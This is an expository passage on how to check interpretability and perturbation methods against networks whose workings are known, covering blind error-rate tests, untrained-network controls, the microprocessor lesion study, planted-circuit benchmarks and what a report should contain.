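Armstrong extends this to populations of units whose tuning curves have the same shape and differ only in their preferred stimulus. The same equation then applies separately to each pattern of activity across the population. Perturbing one unit affects the others only through recurrent connections, so the way the change spreads reveals the recurrent weights.

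Perturbations alone would not be enough either, because the response to $b$ doesn't depend on the input weight $\sigma$. Two networks with the same feedback and different input weights would respond identically to every such perturbation but differently to stimuli. Measuring both responses can test a specific theory. If a network's activity adjusts to reconstruct the input with the least error, its weights must satisfy $\lambda = 1 - \sigma^2$. It then multiplies a stimulus by $1/\sigma$ and a perturbation by $1/\sigma^2$, so a unit that doubles its stimulus should quadruple a perturbation. Both of the units above double their stimulus but don't quadruple a perturbation, so they fail this test.

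## Checking the method on systems whose workings are known

We know the weights of Armstrong's two units, so we can check whether an experiment distinguishes them. A similar check can measure how often a whole perturbation analysis is correct. The experimenter builds networks that must use one representation, another, or a mixture, runs the same experiment on each without knowing which is which, and counts the mistakes.

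### Measuring the error rate

The first step is to build networks whose representations are known for certain. Suppose the task is to sort clips of a stick figure into two classes. In one class the figure walks forwards with its arms up. In the other it walks backwards with its arms down, and its leg positions are the same but in reverse order. A network that scores each frame separately and averages the scores can use only the arms, while a network that first deletes the arms from every frame can use only the order of the leg positions. The experimenter can then add the two networks' scores in known proportions to make a network that uses both cues.

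Deleting the arms is safer than making them random during training, because a network that relies mainly on walking direction could still give random arms some weight and get every clip right.

One person then gives the networks code numbers, and another runs the experiment and records a verdict for each network before learning what it uses. The second person sets the cut-offs for these verdicts on a separate batch of networks, because tuning them on the test batch would make the error rate look too low. The table gives an invented result for 40 networks of each kind.

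| What the network uses | Verdict: posture | Verdict: order | Verdict: mixture | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture | 36 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Order | 1 | 28 | 6 | 5 |
| Mixture | 12 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Nothing (untrained) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

The analysis gets 90% of the posture networks right, but that is not the probability that a verdict of "posture" is correct. Among the trained networks, 49 received that verdict and 36 of them deserved it, which is 73%. Even this figure assumes that the three kinds are equally common. If 80% of the networks in actual use were mixtures and 10% were of each pure kind, only 27% of "posture" verdicts would be correct:

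$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.025 + 0.8\times0.3} = 0.27$$

Most of the wrong "posture" verdicts in the table come from mixtures, so the next version of the experiment should include clips with weaker posture cues, where the contribution of order would be easier to see.

The sample size here is the number of networks, however many clips each one receives. With 36 correct verdicts out of 40, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 77% to 96%. If an analysis makes no mistakes on 20 networks, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The 40 networks should start from different random weights and preferably include several designs, since the analysis might fail in the same way on every network of one design.

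### Untrained networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, for which standard methods still find plausible explanations. Perturbation experiments can go wrong in the same way. If an experimenter tries 20 irrelevant perturbations and accepts a 5% risk of a false effect on each, the chance of at least one false effect is 64%.

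The remedy in the paper is to run the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network as well. If $k$ of them give a result at least as strong as the trained network's, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

If three of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.04. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value of 0.048 if none of them matches or beats the trained network.

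Comparing a trained network with copies that have random weights can change a conclusion. In one experiment, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, a language model, much better than guessing would. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies with random weights. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45, where 1 would be perfect prediction, from the model's input embeddings, the numbers that stand for each word before any layer has processed it. They still reached about 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers did significantly better than the random ones only towards the end of the network, so anyone comparing the probes just with guessing would have wrongly concluded that the earlier layers had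 added information that was already in the input.

Untrained networks are a weaker control for experiments that measure accuracy. An untrained network is already at chance, so no perturbation can reduce its accuracy and the analysis should easily return "undecided". A harder control keeps the random layers fixed and trains only the last one. This network may perform well above chance, although training has not shaped its features. Experimenters can also use networks trained on shuffled labels, or stopped early in training, to test, for example, whether an effect depends on learning the task at all.

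### Lesions in a microprocessor

In the best-known test on a fully understood system, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor processor in the Apple I. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

For the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors in this way stopped all three games, and 1,565 had no effect. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

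Those 186 transistors implement simple operations such as adding two bits, and none is specialised for a game. Donkey Kong doesn't start without some of them, but calling these "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong, as would labelling any of the others by game. Similarly, an ablation that stops a network from recognising only one action does not show that the ablated units represent that action.

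Recording activity was misleading too. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although Jonas and Kording knew that the five of these they examined had no direct connection with it. A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors picked out real signals, including the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but these revealed little about how the chip processes information.

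*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* anticipated the lesion result in a thought experiment. A neuropsychologist gathers a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with display problems share damage to the video card. She has located a necessary part but still can't explain how the computer works.

Jonas and Kording accept much of the objection that a microprocessor is unlike a brain. They agree that brains are analogue and far more parallel, have cells with many more inputs, and are products of evolution. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study, because it is small and deterministic, has only one type of transistor, and allows any manipulation the experimenter likes. They see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

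The reply is persuasive for methods meant to work on any complex system, but less so for a method that depends on a property the chip lacks. For example, a small change to a trained network's activations usually changes its scores slightly, which makes it possible to measure a threshold, whereas a transistor is either on or off.

Jonas and Kording also tested broad searches more than specific hypotheses. They point out that they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled which code the processor was running, and that they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained them. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors was an adder could run one program that only adds and another that only moves data. If the group is an adder, lesioning it should disrupt the first program but not the second. The microprocessor study is therefore strong evidence against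 inferring a component's function directly from the effect of a lesion, but weak evidence against using perturbations designed to distinguish between stated hypotheses.

### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, recommend studying artificial networks as practice for neuroscience, because researchers can measure everything about them and still struggle to explain them. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, develops this idea into a programme. She argues that artificial networks are a better test than a microprocessor because they share basic properties with the brain: many simple units work in parallel, each responding to a weighted sum of its inputs, and learning sets the weights. The networks only have to satisfy the assumptions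 of the method under test, even if they work differently from the brain.

Lindsay grades the outcome of each test on four levels. At the lowest level, the method gives no interpretable result. At the second, the result offers some intuition but does not suggest an experiment. At the third, the result suggests an experiment, but the experiment's outcome does not support it. At the fourth, the experiment confirms it. One of her examples is a network that classifies handwritten digits with several kinds of noise added. Suppose an analysis separates the network's activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If that description is right, removing the noise patterns should improve the network's accuracy, which the experimenter can test.

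This procedure does not require anyone to know how the network works, which Lindsay counts as an advantage. An analyst who knows the right answer may steer towards it without noticing, although blind testing largely solves this problem. Designers who plant an answer will also choose a tidy mechanism of a kind they already expect, whereas trained networks may use mechanisms that nobody has thought of, and blind testing does not help with that. However, a successful prediction is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer, because a rival account may have made the same prediction. Networks with planted mechanisms can therefore be used to measure the method's error rate, and ordinary trained networks can be used to test whether it still makes correct predictions on less tidy systems.

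Lindsay also considers the objection that gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, is unlike evolution and development. She replies that whether this difference affects a given method is an empirical question, and that networks trained with more brain-like learning rules could help answer it. The objection matters less when the system of interest is itself an artificial network. In that case, the remaining concern is whether small test networks resemble large ones closely enough.

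### Networks with planted mechanisms

The planted cross in Borji and Lin's digit images was a small test of this kind, with a single known feature. *InterpBench* (2024) provides a larger test, with 86 transformers whose circuits are known. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. The designers specified each circuit, then trained the network so that copying activations between runs would change its output as expected from that circuit.

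Because the right circuits are known, the benchmark can be used to score methods for finding them. ACDC, an automated method, did substantially better than two versions of an older technique called subnetwork probing, and was statistically indistinguishable from a method that estimates the effect of each connection from gradients. The developers argue that a method that fails on these networks will not work on the most advanced language models. That is plausible, though a method might fail here because it relies on some feature of naturally trained networks that these networks lack. Success on the benchmark is less informative, because ordinary networks have no tidy circuit specified in advance.

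*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) applies the idea to a simulated zebrafish that responds to visual stimuli. Researchers can see all of the simulation's connections and internal states, so they can check whether the best-ranked model has recovered the true mechanism. With recordings from a real animal, they can only rank models against one another.

The top-ranked model can be the wrong one even when the correct model is among the candidates. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested how well researchers can identify a brain's architecture by measuring how similar its activity is to a network's. They replaced the brain with a network of known architecture and compared it with six candidates, one of which had the same architecture but, in nearly all cases, different starting weights. There was no noise, and they sampled 3,000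 units in each layer, far more than a typical experiment records from a brain area.

When each candidate was scored by how well a weighted sum of its activations predicted the target's, the right architecture usually scored highest. But for several layers of three of the targets, a wrong one did. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, the best match was the recurrent network CORnet-S, so a researcher would have wrongly inferred that the target had feedback. With a different similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, the right architecture scored highest for every target, although sometimes by a narrow margin.

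To summarise that margin, they used an index that compares the matching candidate's score with the average of the others:

$$\text{index} = \frac{s_{\text{match}} - \bar s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{match}} + \bar s_{\text{other}}}$$

Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give an index of 0.14, and equal scores give 0. The index was higher with photographs and realistic synthetic objects than with images of texture and noise, so the choice of stimuli affected how well the experiment could separate the candidates.

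They then removed the exact architecture from the list and asked only whether the target was convolutional or a transformer. Across 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, scores varied so much within each class that the two classes overlapped in most layers. A researcher who had tested only one network of each class could easily have reached the wrong answer.

These results concern similarity scores, not perturbation experiments, so their error rates don't apply to a test of whether a network represents flat views or 3D structure, which needs its own confusion table.

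### The data can rank only the listed hypotheses

A low error rate on known networks still leaves a problem with unknown ones, which is that the right hypothesis may not be on the list. Bayes' rule makes this explicit. If $D$ is the result and $H_1, H_2, \dots$ are the listed hypotheses, then

$$P(H_i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(D \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

The sum in the denominator covers only the hypotheses on the list. Suppose a network passes a test that 10% of networks using flat views and 80% of those using 3D structure would pass. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the probability of 3D structure is now 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. But the list omits networks that use a mixture of the two, and suppose 70% of those would also pass.

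| Hypothesis | Probability of passing | Posterior with two hypotheses | Posterior with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat views (2D) | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 3D structure | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Mixture | 0.7 | Not listed | 0.44 |

The result is the same, and 3D structure is still eight times as probable as flat views. But a conclusion that looked fairly safe is now no more likely to be right than wrong.

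The confusion table has the same weakness. Without its row of mixtures, 36 of the 37 "posture" verdicts on trained networks would be correct, or 97% instead of 73%.

One partial safeguard is to reserve some probability for unlisted hypotheses. Suppose the experimenter reserves 20% and splits the rest equally between 2D and 3D. The probability of the result under an unlisted hypothesis is unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The posterior for 3D structure therefore lies between 0.57 and 0.89, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting 0.89 alone.

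It also helps to check how well the leading hypothesis predicts the data in absolute terms. If the two likelihoods had been 0.001 and 0.008, the posterior for 3D structure would still be 0.89, even though the result would be very unlikely under both hypotheses. This check can reveal that a hypothesis is missing from the list, but not if the leading hypothesis and the missing one both fit the data well.

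Once a rival explanation is included, the choice of test again matters more than the amount of data. If 3D structure is the correct explanation, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favor over the mixture would typically take about 116 independently trained networks with the test above. It would take only about three with a test that 90% of 3D networks and 20% of mixtures would pass.

A hypothesis is identifiable if the possible data could distinguish it from its rivals. Some hypotheses are not identifiable with a given kind of test. Breuel proved, for example, that error rates alone cannot distinguish the best view-based observer from the best 3D observer. Integration and the extreme-sample strategy are identifiable if the clips are well chosen.

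### Several explanations inside one network

Access to the internals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many parts of the network could compute XOR perfectly on their own, and each part had several valid interpretations.

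They also tested two different algorithms by changing an intermediate value in each, making the corresponding change in the network, and comparing the outputs. Each algorithm matched the network perfectly in more than one place.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simpler example. Two units, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Ablating either unit (setting it to 0) doesn't change the output, because the other is sufficient. This redundancy hides a unit's contribution much as compensation after an ablation does. The results fit a network that works through A, through B, or through both. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple.

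Other interventions can distinguish the explanations. If the input is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only A. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but finding them may be the hardest part in a large network.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some want to find the one algorithm that the network implements, so for them a second perfect explanation means the work isn't finished. Others accept any explanation that predicts what the network will do and how to change it. Many questions in perturbation experiments are coarse enough to avoid part of this dispute. If ten explanations remain after testing and all of them involve the order of frames, the experimenter can conclude, without choosing among them, that the network uses order.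 Gao and Ganguli similarly suggest that neuroscientists study the whole set of models that fit the data and look for what they have in common.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without first stating what it is. If the method proves reliable, an experimenter could compare an unknown network with networks built to have known mechanisms, although a match would still depend on which networks were available.

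### What a report should contain

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, finds no widely accepted standards for evaluating explanations of networks' internals. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes that such explanations should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Readers can judge whether an explanation based on a perturbation experiment meets these criteria only if the report includes certain details, which the table illustrates with van Dijk and de Croon's experiment on depth.

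| Part of the report | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Every candidate, including mixtures | The network uses vertical position, apparent size or an average of the two |
| Predictions | What each candidate predicts for each test, written down beforehand | If a car only shrinks to a third of its size, position predicts no change in distance and size predicts three times the distance |
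| Controls | Tests that show the network can cope with the altered input | Size and position change together, as they would for a real car |
| Effect sizes | How much the answer changes, with its uncertainty across networks | When only size changes, the estimated distance stays the same |
| Range of inputs | The kinds of stimulus and strengths of perturbation tested | Road scenes, with cars moved to up to three times their original distance |
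| Alternatives not excluded | Hypotheses that fit the same results | The network may use size when it can't find where the car meets the road |

The report should also give the number of separately trained networks and the analysis's error rate on networks whose workings are known, or say that nobody has measured that rate. Lindsay recommends deciding in advance which networks and analyses to test, and reporting every planned test whatever its outcome. Otherwise readers see only the perturbations that worked and can't tell how many others the experimenter tried.

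Exploratory work needs more freedom because its purpose is to find hypotheses. A classification image that suggests an unexpected cue is useful even before anyone has calculated its error rate. The experimenter should report the cue as a hypothesis, write down what it predicts, and test those predictions on new networks and stimuli.
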